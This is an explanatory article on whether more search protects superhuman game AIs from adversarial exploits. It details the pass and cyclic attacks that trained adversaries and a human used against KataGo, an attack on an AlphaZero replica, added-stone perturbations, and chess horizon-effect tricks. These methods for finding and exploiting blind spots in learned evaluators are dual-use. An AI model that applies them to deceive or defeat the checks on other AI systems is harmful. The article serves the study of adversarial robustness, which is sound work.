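# Whether search and inference-time computation protect capable agents from adversarial exploits

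## Search, learned evaluators and exploits

Inference-time compute is the computation an AI system uses when it runs, as opposed to the computation its developers used to train it. A Go program uses it to look ahead through possible continuations before playing a move. A language model, which writes text piece by piece, uses it mostly to write out reasoning before answering. More inference-time compute usually improves results, and users can add it without retraining the system.

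An adversarial exploit makes a capable system fail by steering it into situations that it handles badly. The evidence so far is mixed on whether more inference-time compute protects against exploits. KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human, loses to a simple trick strategy even when it examines millions of positions per move, while studies of language models report that longer reasoning often makes attacks fail. Go is a convenient place to begin because the game has exact rules and a definite winner, and anyone can change how much a Go program searches and measure the effect on its results.

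### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures it and removes all its stones from the board.

A group of stones is permanently safe, or alive, if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. If a black group has only one eye, White can fill all the liberties on the outside and then play on the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. This doesn't work against two eyes, because a white stone played on either one would have no liberties, and the other eye would still be a liberty for Black. A group that can neither make two eyes nor break out is usually dead. A player who misjudges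 whether a large group is alive will usually lose the game.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. No move may recreate an earlier board position, so every game must eventually end. *The game of Go* (Tromp and Taylor, 2014) gives a compact set of rules in which a player's score is the number of their own stones plus the empty points that only their stones border. White normally gets a few extra points for moving second. Human players tend to stop early and agree on which stones are dead. Tromp-Taylor-style computer rules have no such agreement, so a program that passes too soon can lose points over stones that a human opponent would have conceded.

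### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A neural network takes a board position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move, which roughly indicates which moves deserve attention, and a single number that estimates how the game will turn out. People usually call the parts that produce these outputs the policy network and the value network, though in these programs they belong to one network. The value network is an evaluator, meaning a learned component that scores a position or, in a language model, a partial line of reasoning.

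The program could simply play the move with the highest probability. Instead it runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of future positions one position at a time and spends more effort on the lines that look promising. One pass down the tree is a visit, and the number of visits per move measures the search budget. A visit has four steps:

1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest total under the formula below, until it steps to a position that is not yet in the tree. On the opponent's turns it applies the same formula from the opponent's side.
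2. Expansion. The search adds the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluation. The network reads the new position once and returns a value and a set of move probabilities. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the exact result and the network's estimate plays no part.
4. Backup. The search carries the value back up the path it took. Every move on that path gains one visit, and the new value enters that move's running average.

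The selection rule is to follow the move *a* with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of all the positions the search has evaluated below move *a*, from the point of view of the player choosing the move. P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of visits to it so far, and N is the total number of visits across all candidate moves at that position. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, sets it to 1.1.

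In an invented example of how the two terms trade off, the search has made 100 visits from some position. Move A has a policy probability of 0.6, 60 visits and an average value of 0.55, so its total is 0.55 + 1.1 × 0.6 × 10 / 61, or about 0.66. Move B has a probability of 0.05, two visits and an average value of 0.50, so its total is about 0.68. The next visit goes to B, although its average value is lower. If that visit leaves B's average unchanged, B's total drops to about 0.64 and A again has the higher total.

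The formula also means that the search needs many visits to find a good move if the policy network gives it a low probability. KataGo gives a move with no visits a provisional Q somewhat below the average for the position, and the reduction is close to 0.2 once the search has tried all the likely moves. If the best move is worth about that average, a move with a policy probability of 0.001 gets its first visit only when 1.1 × 0.001 × √N passes 0.2, which takes about 33,000 visits to that position. At a probability of 0.0001, it takes about 3.3 million. Positions deep in the tree receive only a small share of the total visits, so such a move can remain unvisited there for a very long time. During training, Wu adds random noise to the policy probabilities at the top of the tree to help the search find unexpected moves.

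When the budget runs out, the program chooses a move based on visit counts, typically the most-visited one. Search makes the program much stronger than the network alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, at 5,185 Elo with five seconds of search per move and its network alone at 3,055. Even a 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins three games in four.

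Search also produces the training data. The program plays against itself, and its developers train the policy network to imitate the search's visit counts and the value network to predict who won. Better networks strengthen the search, which then gives the networks better targets. But the data come from games between near-copies of one player. Training against the current version of oneself can lead to overfitting, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The search has a similar limitation during play because it uses the program's own networks to predict the opponent's replies. KataGo has had little practice against moves it would never consider playing, and its search spends few visits on them.

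### Tree search, sampling and longer reasoning

Language models can also use MCTS, a form of tree search with a separate evaluator. The nodes of the tree are then partial lines of reasoning, and the evaluator may be a process reward model, which scores each written step. The evaluator's scores steer the search as it runs, so an early scoring mistake also changes where the rest of the budget goes.

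A simpler method, called best-of-N, is to sample many complete answers and return the one that an evaluator scores highest. The evaluator chooses among the answers but does not influence what the model writes. Taking more samples makes it more likely that at least one answer is good, but also more likely that a bad answer is scored too highly.

Most of the language-model studies that report protection examine longer written chains of reasoning. A single model keeps writing before it commits to an answer, and it may try a different approach or notice an error and go back. No separate evaluator is involved, so the same model that may have made the mistake also does any checking.

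Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that simulating alternatives and self-reflection can make a system more robust, and they count KataGo's tree search as a substantial amount of both. That description is fair, but a Go program's search uses exact rules and a numerical evaluator, while a chain of reasoning has neither, so a failure of one is weak evidence about the other.

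### Adversarial policies and exploitability

An adversarial policy is a strategy that beats a particular opponent, the victim, by exploiting its weaknesses, without being strong in general. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea using simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a second humanoid tries to block it. The researchers kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it. Fixing the victim's policy turns a two-player game into a single-player problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) can tackle. The new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal one. It never stood up; it lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner lost control of its movements.

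The blocker won because training had selected contortions that worked against this one runner. That training took less than 3% of the timesteps used to train the runner. The wins depended on the runner seeing the blocker rather than on physical obstruction, because when Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games. Unusual behavior alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

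Wang and colleagues use the same pattern to test whether a win in Go counts as an exploit. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the adversary. A program that was simply better at Go than KataGo would not lose to amateurs. They also report how much compute the adversary used alongside its win rate, because otherwise training a copy of KataGo for longer could count as an attack.

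Exploitability puts a number on the worst case. Take a fixed strategy π, and let v* be the value of the game, meaning what a player earns when both sides play perfectly. Let b(π) be the best response, the opponent strategy that does the most damage to π. The exploitability of π is then

v* − v(π, b(π))

where the second term is what π earns against its best response. (In games where the two seats differ, researchers average over both.) In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v* is 0. A player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. One who plays rock 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly loses 0.1 per round on average to an opponent who always plays paper, so the exploitability is 0.1.

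Nobody can compute exact exploitability for Go, which has around 10^170 decision points. Researchers can instead train an opponent and measure how much it wins, which gives a lower bound. Even the exact value would be a crude measure. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) observe that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also considering how hard the exploit is to learn, for example how much training the attacker needed.

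Poker programs can play almost evenly against each other and still lose heavily to an opponent built to exploit them. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) examined programs from an annual computer poker competition. In the 2016 matches among the top three, the margins were under 24 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Yet a simple attacker that knew each program's strategy and looked one action ahead could win several big blinds per hand. Every program tested was far more exploitable than a player who always folds, who loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Poker has hidden cards and Go does not, so the gap may be a different size in Go.

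A program's rating reflects its average performance against the opponents it happens to meet, so a weakness that none of them targets barely lowers it. Exploitability depends on the one opponent, out of all possible ones, that does best against the program. Self-play may not close the gap between the two measures, even though each copy of the program is trying to beat the other, because a finite training run penalises only the weaknesses that come up when the program plays itself. The proofs that self-play converges to unexploitable strategies apply to idealised versions of it.

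### What search could do with an unlimited budget

In principle, search removes the problem entirely. Every game of Go ends, so the tree of all possible games is finite. A program that could search the whole tree and score only finished games would need no evaluator, and its exploitability would be zero. The selection formula does not rule out such a search. It eventually selects any move with a nonzero policy probability, because √N grows without limit while a neglected move's visit count stays fixed.

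A guarantee about unlimited search can be useless at any real budget. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) analyses AlphaZero's selection rule on a puzzle built to mislead it. At each step the player can stop and take a reward or carry on. The reward for stopping shrinks with every step, and only a player who carries on to the end gets the full prize. For a puzzle 20 steps deep, the paper's worked example puts the number of visits needed to find the prize above 10^200. Its general formula gives a smaller bound, around 10^77, which is still far out of reach. Checking every branch would take about a million steps. The puzzle is artificial because the policy network offers no guidance in it, and the bound would not apply to a search that never revisits finished games.

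Real search budgets are small by comparison. Silver and colleagues used 1,600 visits per move when they trained AlphaGo Zero, and KataGo needs over an hour on high-end consumer hardware to search ten million visits for one move. At that scale, search should still help with captures a few moves ahead. If the search follows those moves, the stones come off the simulated board and the value network no longer has to predict the capture. But the policy network decides which moves the search follows, and almost all the numbers that the search averages come from the value network. An adversary trained against KataGo looks for positions where both networks are wrong. The protection that search provides therefore depends on how often a practical budget corrects these errors instead of repeating them with higher confidence.

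## How often KataGo loses as its search budget grows

Wang and colleagues measured how much search protects KataGo. They trained an adversary against KataGo, then played matches between the two, varying KataGo's visits per move. They used the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. Without search, this network plays at about the level of a weak professional. They estimate that with 512 visits per move, it is more than 600 Elo points above the best human player.

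The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Like KataGo, it chooses its moves by MCTS, but on KataGo's turns in the tree it uses a copy of KataGo's network instead of its own. It can take KataGo's move straight from the policy network, which requires less computation but treats KataGo as though it did not search. It can instead model KataGo exactly by running KataGo's full search on each of those turns, which multiplies the adversary's computation by KataGo's visit count.

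Two attacks worked against KataGo. In the pass attack, KataGo ends the game too early. In the cyclic attack, it loses a large ring-shaped group of stones.

| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, cheap model of KataGo | No search | 99.9% (1,048 games) |
| Pass, cheap model | 8 | 15.3% |
| Pass, exact model | 8 | 87.8% |
| Pass, exact model | 16 | 8% |
| Pass, either model | 32 or more | 0% |
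| Cyclic | No search | 100% (1,000 games) |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% (1,000 games) |
| Cyclic, against KataGo with a fix for the pass attack | 4,096 | 95.7% (1,052 games) |
| Cyclic | 1,000,000 | 82% (50 games) |
| Cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% (50 games) |

### The pass attack

The pass attack depends on how computer Go rules score unfinished positions. The adversary takes one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and scatters stones there that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo passes before capturing them, and the adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary gets points for its corner, while KataGo gets none for empty areas that also border the adversary's stones.

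KataGo's value network is badly wrong in these positions. In a sample of 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move it predicted, on average, a win by about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that people would normally remove the dead stones before counting, and that KataGo would then have won. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the match rules at least as often as under any others, and that they had configured it to play by those rules, with its optional features for human-style endings turned off. Passing was a blunder under those rules, but the objection makes the pass attack weaker evidence that KataGo misunderstands Go itself.

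A small amount of search stopped the attack, probably because the loss is only two moves away: KataGo passes, the adversary passes, and the game ends. A search that follows those moves gets the true result from the rules.

Most of the apparent protection at eight visits came from the adversary's failure to predict an opponent that searches. The adversary won only 15.3% of games with the lower-compute model, but 87.8% with the exact model against the same KataGo using the same search. From 32 visits on, even the exact model did not help.

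### The cyclic attack

To look for other weaknesses, the team barred KataGo from passing until it had no useful moves left. The pass adversary then lost every game. They trained a new adversary against this patched KataGo, first against weak early networks that did not search and finally against the strongest network at 131,072 visits per move. This training produced the cyclic attack, which works against KataGo with or without the patch.

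The team's Go expert analysed one of these games. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so poorly that KataGo's estimated win probability rose above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo.

At move 74 the adversary began to use the dead-looking stones. KataGo's stones joined into a ring around them, and over the next hundred or so moves the adversary surrounded the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it played elsewhere. After that KataGo could no longer save the ring, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

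For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network does not detect when information has travelled all the way round a ring of stones, so it counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. Rings are rare in normal play, which would explain why self-play did not correct the error.

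*Cyclic attack*, a web page of sample games from the same team, lists eight games against KataGo with ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. The result depends almost entirely on the capture, because the adversary gives up most of the board to set up the ring and has little left if the capture fails.

### How much search helped against the cyclic attack

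The matches at 4,096, one million and ten million visits are the fairest comparison because they used the same unpatched network. The adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% to 82% and then to 72%. The first drop is much too large to be due to chance.

The drop in the adversary's win rate from 82% at one million visits to 72% at ten million could easily be chance. For 41 wins in 50 games, the exact 95% confidence interval (a range of underlying win rates that fit the result reasonably well) runs from about 69% to 91%. For 36 wins, it runs from about 58% to 84%. A difference of five games is too small to establish that the tenfold increase in search helped KataGo at all. An appendix to the paper gives the win rate at ten million visits as 76.7% instead of 72%, which is also well inside the 58% to 84% interval. Even at a win rate of 58%, the adversary would win more games than it lost.

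Wang and colleagues also ran the two largest searches differently from the smaller ones. To finish the games in a reasonable time, they used 10 parallel threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million. Each parallel thread selects positions to search before the other threads' results are available, which tends to make KataGo weaker for a given number of visits. KataGo might have played somewhat better with ten million visits on a single thread.

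It would also have been even less practical. KataGo made about 150 moves in even the shortest of the published games at that setting. At over an hour per move on consumer hardware, a game of that length would take more than six days. ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, used about a hundredth as much search in its games against top professionals.

The extra search achieved little when measured in Elo points. KataGo's results against the adversary correspond to a deficit of about 620 points at 4,096 visits and about 160 at ten million, so multiplying the search budget by about 2,400 gained it roughly 460 points. The team estimates that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, only a 50-fold increase, is worth more than 800 points to an earlier KataGo network in ordinary play.

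The contrast between the two attacks comes partly from how the adversaries trained. The pass adversary trained only against KataGo without search, while the cyclic adversary trained against increasing amounts of search. About halfway through its training, the cyclic adversary was already using rings to beat KataGo without search, but it struggled against KataGo with search until close to the end. If the team had stopped training halfway, modest search would have looked like a good defence against the cyclic attack too.

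KataGo's developer has since added ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new cyclic adversary that still won 56% of its games against a May 2024 network using 65,536 visits.

### Human players and other Go programs

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. The team's *Human games* web page includes wins against KataGo and Leela Zero, a separate open-source program, each with 100,000 visits per move. Top professionals normally cannot beat either program at that setting.

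Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, an online Go server. In the game he lost, the capture worked, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He even beat this program after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

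These results make it unlikely that the trained adversary relied on an exact sequence of moves. Pelrine won with the same general plan without a copy of the opponent's network to consult during the games. The plan was to get the program to surround a small group, then surround the resulting ring and capture it before the program defended.

The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. In both matches it predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network, so its predictions were often wrong. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. His games and the adversary's used different budgets, so the results are not directly comparable, but his wins and the win at 100,000 visits suggest that 6.1% understates how vulnerable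 Leela Zero is.

### An attack on AlphaZero

At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero with a similar method. Their attacker's search also used the victim's policy. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move.

The replica is private and has never played KataGo or a human, so its strength is uncertain. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with other programs, and their estimates ranged from about the level of the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman. The result is still useful because a different team, using a different program, also found that search made the attack less successful but that the attacker still won most of the games.

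If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the attacker plays each colour equally often, the attacker's 65% win rate means an exploitability of at least 0.30, compared with at least 0.80 for the replica without search. The same calculation for KataGo gives a lower bound of 1.00 without search, which is the maximum possible, and about 0.44 at ten million visits.

### Positions with added stones

Lan and colleagues took positions from recorded games, rather than training an opponent, and added one or two stones that should make no difference, such as a stone in territory that already clearly belongs to one side. They counted a stone as making no difference if adding it changed the estimated win rate about as little as passing would. The estimates came from KataGo with 800 visits. An attack on a game succeeded if at least one altered position from that game led the program to replace a good move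 with one that lowered its win rate by at least 50 percentage points.

They tested KataGo with different amounts of search on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

| KataGo's visits | Success with one added stone | Success with up to two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A very small search did not help KataGo. With one added stone, it may have made KataGo slightly more vulnerable, as the attacks' success rate rose from 84% to 100%, a difference of three games. At 50 visits, the attacks failed much more often. In one example where KataGo still went wrong at 50 visits, the policy network gave the correct move such a low probability that the search did not discover how good it was.

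Search also made the remaining mistakes harder to spot. Three amateur players checked a sample of the altered positions and could confirm every mistake the network made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search. Lan and colleagues explain that looking ahead tends to rule out the most obvious errors.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes recent moves as input, so adding a stone of KataGo's colour gives it a move history in which KataGo has just played a pointless move. And an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

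Some of Lan and colleagues' results support this objection. They found that the attacks often worked because the network relied too heavily on the last move. Averaging its move probabilities over two orderings of the recent moves cut the attacks' success rate without search from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. This protected KataGo better than 25 visits of search did. They also acknowledge having had no systematic way to steer a real game into such positions. Their experiment is better evidence of what a small search can correct than of how often KataGo would lose to an opponent.

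### Other explanations for the falling win rate

In the KataGo matches, the adversary won less often as KataGo searched more. Search may have helped KataGo judge the dangerous positions correctly, but Wang and colleagues give three other possible explanations.

The adversary may predict KataGo less well as KataGo searches more, since its low-compute model assumes that KataGo does not search. There is good evidence that this matters. An earlier cyclic adversary, trained against at most 256 visits, won less often as KataGo's budget grew when it used a low-compute model, but won all its games with the exact model. The strongest adversary lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. In 5 of those losses, it made a mistake after reaching a winning position. With a more accurate model of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions. If it had gone on to win those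 games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

The adversary also trained against KataGo at no more than 131,072 visits, while the largest test used ten million, about 76 times as many. Adversaries can specialise narrowly in the opponents they train against. The pass adversary had stopped training against an older, weaker network, and its win rate against that network fell to around 22% as it learned to beat the strongest KataGo network. A lower win rate at ten million visits could partly reflect the same kind of mismatch, which further training at that budget might remove.

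Finally, a KataGo that searches more might just form fewer rings. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one, even if they are bad at telling which mushrooms are poisonous. Something similar may have happened with a very early KataGo network. The adversary began to lose to it more often partway through training, and Pelrine's team suspected that this network was making many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the group under attack.

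A drop in the number of rings does not seem to explain why KataGo loses less often at moderate budgets. The team examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits, and in all ten the adversary had formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring within its next two turns but let it escape, in some cases because it wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but its moves would also have made sense as routine play by a side that was far ahead, so they don't show that it had detected the threat.

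All three explanations concern whole games, where the adversary and the choice of positions can both affect the result. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested KataGo on fixed positions from games it had lost. With enough extra visits, it chose a winning move in most of them.

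## The horizon effect and exploits beyond a search's reach

A search can choose a losing move because the decisive event lies beyond the part of the tree it examines. Chess programmers met this problem decades before anyone attacked KataGo. Hans Berliner called it the horizon effect, and his 1973 paper, *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, traces it to an interaction between the function that scores positions and the rules that decide where a search stops.

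### Fixed-depth search in chess

The best chess programs of the early 1970s looked about five half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one player's turn. At the end of each sequence of moves, they scored the position with a formula that counted the pieces and added points for features such as a well-placed knight. Anything that would happen later could affect the program's choice only if the formula happened to reflect it.

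A piece count is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If a line ends with White's queen taking a rook that a black pawn defends, the count puts White a rook ahead, although Black is about to take the queen. Programmers therefore added a quiescence search. At the end of each line, the program kept examining moves, usually only captures, until the exchanges were over, and then scored the position.

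Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives an example in which this is not enough. A black pawn attacks White's bishop. If the bishop retreats, another black pawn can advance and trap it. The program searches three half-moves ahead. If the bishop retreats at once, the search includes the pawn's advance, and the captures that follow show that White loses the bishop.

The program then finds an alternative in which White pushes a pawn that threatens a knight, Black takes the pawn, and the bishop retreats. That uses up the three half-moves. The quiescence search finds no capture that wins the bishop, because the move that traps it is an ordinary pawn advance. So the program gives up a pawn to save a bishop it will lose anyway.

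On the next turn the threat is still there, and the program searches for another delay, such as giving up a rook for one of Black's bishops. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a clear advantage into a hopeless position.

Berliner also describes the reverse error, in which a temporary gain looks permanent. In his example, White wants a knight on a strong central square, but a black pawn can drive it away immediately. The program, playing White, first exchanges pawns and rooks, so the knight arrives on the last half-move of the search and the pawn's reply falls outside it. White has then committed to exchanges that achieve nothing.

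An early fix extended the most promising line by two half-moves to check that its advantage lasted. This exposes the mistake in the bishop example, but it only catches threats that take one move to carry out. Berliner concludes that moving the horizon further away cannot solve the problem in general.

Later programmers let the depth vary from line to line. Kaindl's *Searching to Variable Depth in Computer Chess* improves the quiescence search and studies a method in which some moves do not count towards the depth limit. Another method, singular extensions, searches deeper wherever a player has only one good move. The Chessprogramming wiki traces this idea to a 1986 game in which the programs Bebe and Lachex played through a long forced sequence before either program's search showed that Bebe was lost. In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu list a strong emphasis on search extensions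 among the reasons their program beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

All these methods rely on some sign that a position needs a deeper search, such as a capture, a check or a single good reply. They can also miss simple solutions. Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, used chess knowledge to narrow its search and regularly searched ten half-moves deep, twice as deep as the best programs of the time. It solved some problems with long solutions but failed on others that a shallow search of every move would have solved.

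### Using the horizon against a chess computer

People soon learned to exploit the horizon effect. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), first published in German in 1983, explains how to save a lost game against a popular chess computer on one of its lower levels. The computer, playing Black, has several pawns and a knight stuck in the corner. If White takes the knight at once, Black's king advances and the pawns win.

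Friedel instead moves the white king one step away from the knight. The computer considers advancing its own king, which would win, but its search finds that the white king can then come back and win the knight. It gives away a pawn to push that loss past its horizon. Two moves later it gives away another, and the game is a draw.

The trick depends on the white king's distance from the knight. If the king stayed beside the knight, Friedel explains, the search would quickly show that the knight was lost anyway, and the computer would abandon it and win. Stronger search has since removed some of these weaknesses. In another position from the article, where many 1983 programs threw away a win, a modern engine running in a web browser wins with a thousandth of a second per move.

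### Testing KataGo on the positions it lost

KataGo's search has no fixed depth limit, but it can still miss a capture that is some moves away. To find out how much search KataGo would need to avoid this, Wang and colleagues took ten games that it had lost at 1,600 visits per move to an older version of the cyclic adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. In each game, the team's Go expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won with best play. The team then ran KataGo's search on that position with larger budgets and recorded which move it ranked first.

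The expert chose positions with fairly clear right and wrong moves. Many other positions had several moves that postponed the outcome, typically by making a threat the opponent had to answer. When KataGo ranked such a move first, the team counted the result as inconclusive.

The team also tested six positions in which the adversary would capture the ring three moves after KataGo's mistake. Each stone played counts as one move in Go, so the three moves are one by the adversary, KataGo's reply and the capture.

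| Visits | Ten positions: winning move | Inconclusive | Losing move | Six three-move traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The zeros in the first row arise because the team chose positions from games KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. The rest of the table is good evidence that search helps. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in 13 of the 16 positions. At a rate of ten million visits an hour, that search takes about three minutes, which is slow but practical. The improvement was not perfectly steady. In one position, KataGo ranked a winning move first at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive move at 100,000, and a winning move again at 250,000.

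These results also rule out the explanation that KataGo loses less often with more search just because it forms fewer rings. In these positions, the dangerous ring is already on the board.

Even a three-move trap can require a lot of search. KataGo got all but one such position right with 500,000 visits. It still got that one wrong with a million visits, but got it right with 2.5 million.

KataGo did much worse against the fully trained adversary. Wang and colleagues picked five random games that the adversary had won against KataGo playing with a million visits, and again found the last position from which KataGo could have won. They then gave KataGo one billion visits, roughly 100 times as many as programs typically use in computer tournaments, and it chose a losing move in all five positions. KataGo had lost these games by wide margins, from 97.5 to 189.5 points, according to FAR AI's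 *Game analysis*, a web page with records of the games.

Five positions are too few for a precise estimate. Even if KataGo would fail on only about half of all such positions, it would fail on all five about 3% of the time. The team also chose positions in which KataGo had already failed with a million visits. The result is still strong evidence that KataGo would fail on some of these positions with any search budget people could use in a real game.

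### How far ahead the capture was

The fully trained adversary seems to set its traps further ahead of the capture than the older adversary did. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 games that the older adversary won against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 25 that the fully trained adversary won against KataGo with ten million. In each game they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the earliest possible capture of the ring, including any delaying moves KataGo actually played. The average was 6.36 moves in the 1,600-visit games and 8.36 in the ten-million-visit games (p = 0.0143). The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.6 moves.

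Six of the low-search games had three-move traps, while none of the high-search games had a trap shorter than five moves. The team's expert also found the high-search positions more complex, with more plausible moves to consider.

Some of the difference may come from counting only the games that the adversary won. If KataGo with ten million visits escapes from short traps, the adversary loses those games and they drop out of the sample. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect can't be substantial because the adversary won about three-quarters of its games. But removing the six three-move traps from the low-search sample would raise its average from 6.36 to about 7.4, an increase equal to half the measured difference. The adversary probably learned to set longer traps, but the two-move difference may overstate how much its strategy changed.

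The distance to the capture can also change during play. At move 248 of a game on FAR AI's page, KataGo, with 4,096 visits, estimated that it had a 91% chance of winning. The estimate was below 1% at move 250, above 99% at 254, below 1% at 266, 99% at 268 and below 1% at 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move.

These swings happened during a ko fight. In a ko, the players could keep retaking a single stone forever, so the rules require a player to move elsewhere before retaking it. Players use that move to make a threat the opponent has to answer. Each threat and answer delays the result by two moves, which could push the capture out of the search's reach again, like the delaying moves in Berliner's chess example. That would explain the swings, although one game is not enough to confirm it.

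### Why eight moves can be out of reach

MCTS can follow a single line much further than eight moves (four by each side), but it cannot follow every line that far. If each player has 100 legal moves at every turn, there are 10^16 possible sequences of eight moves. With a billion visits, a search that tried every move equally would get between four and five moves deep, so KataGo can look further ahead only by leaving most moves unexplored.

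The number of moves in a sequence is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to find. Berliner describes a chess combination that takes 19 half-moves to reach checkmate, and estimates that 99% of masters would solve it because the main line has few branches. A much shorter sequence can be harder for MCTS to find if it includes moves to which the policy network assigns low probability.

The selection formula shows how few visits such a move gets. Suppose that one move looks best and receives almost all the visits. Its exploration bonus becomes very small, so the search chooses between the two moves mainly by comparing the difference in their average values with the neglected move's bonus. The search returns to the neglected move only when that bonus makes up the difference, so after N visits to the position, the neglected move has received about

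c · P · √N / gap

visits, where P is its policy probability and the gap is how much worse its average value looks.

For example, with c = 1, P = 0.001 and a gap of 0.5, the move has received about six visits after ten million visits to the position and about sixty after a billion, so a hundred times as much search gives it only ten times as many visits. A probability of 0.001 is not extraordinarily low, since spreading the probability evenly over all 361 points would give each one about 0.0028.

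The problem gets much worse if the sequence needs two moves like this. Sixty visits reach the position after the first move, and the formula gives the second move about 0.016 of a visit, so in practice the search never tries it. The first move gets one visit after 250,000 visits to the starting position, while the second gets one after about 1.6 × 10^16. An obvious reply by the other player between the two moves hardly changes the calculation, because almost all the visits that reach that point continue through the reply.

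These numbers are illustrative, and a gap of 0.5 may be too large for the cyclic attack. KataGo usually estimates a high chance of winning until shortly before the capture. To detect the danger, its search must find the adversary's winning moves, but its networks probably rate nearly all the adversary's options as about equally hopeless. If so, the gap is close to zero, and visits divide roughly in proportion to the policy probabilities. A move with a probability of 0.001 would get about 10,000 of ten million visits, or one million of a billion.

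KataGo's lower provisional value for untried moves also delays the first visit to such a move until the position has had about 33,000 visits. In the zero-gap case, a search of ten million visits would therefore find one unlikely move but not a second, because the position where it needed to find the second would get only 10,000 visits. A search of a billion visits would find two but not three. The adversary plays about four moves in an eight-move sequence, so a few unlikely ones can put the capture beyond the search's reach.

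If the search finds a line that is clearly better for the adversary, it quickly gives that line more visits. This doesn't help much while KataGo's value network still rates the ring as safe, because the line looks unpromising until the capture is close. The same error would defeat a singular extension, which searches deeper when a player has only one good move, because the network would rate all the moves as good.

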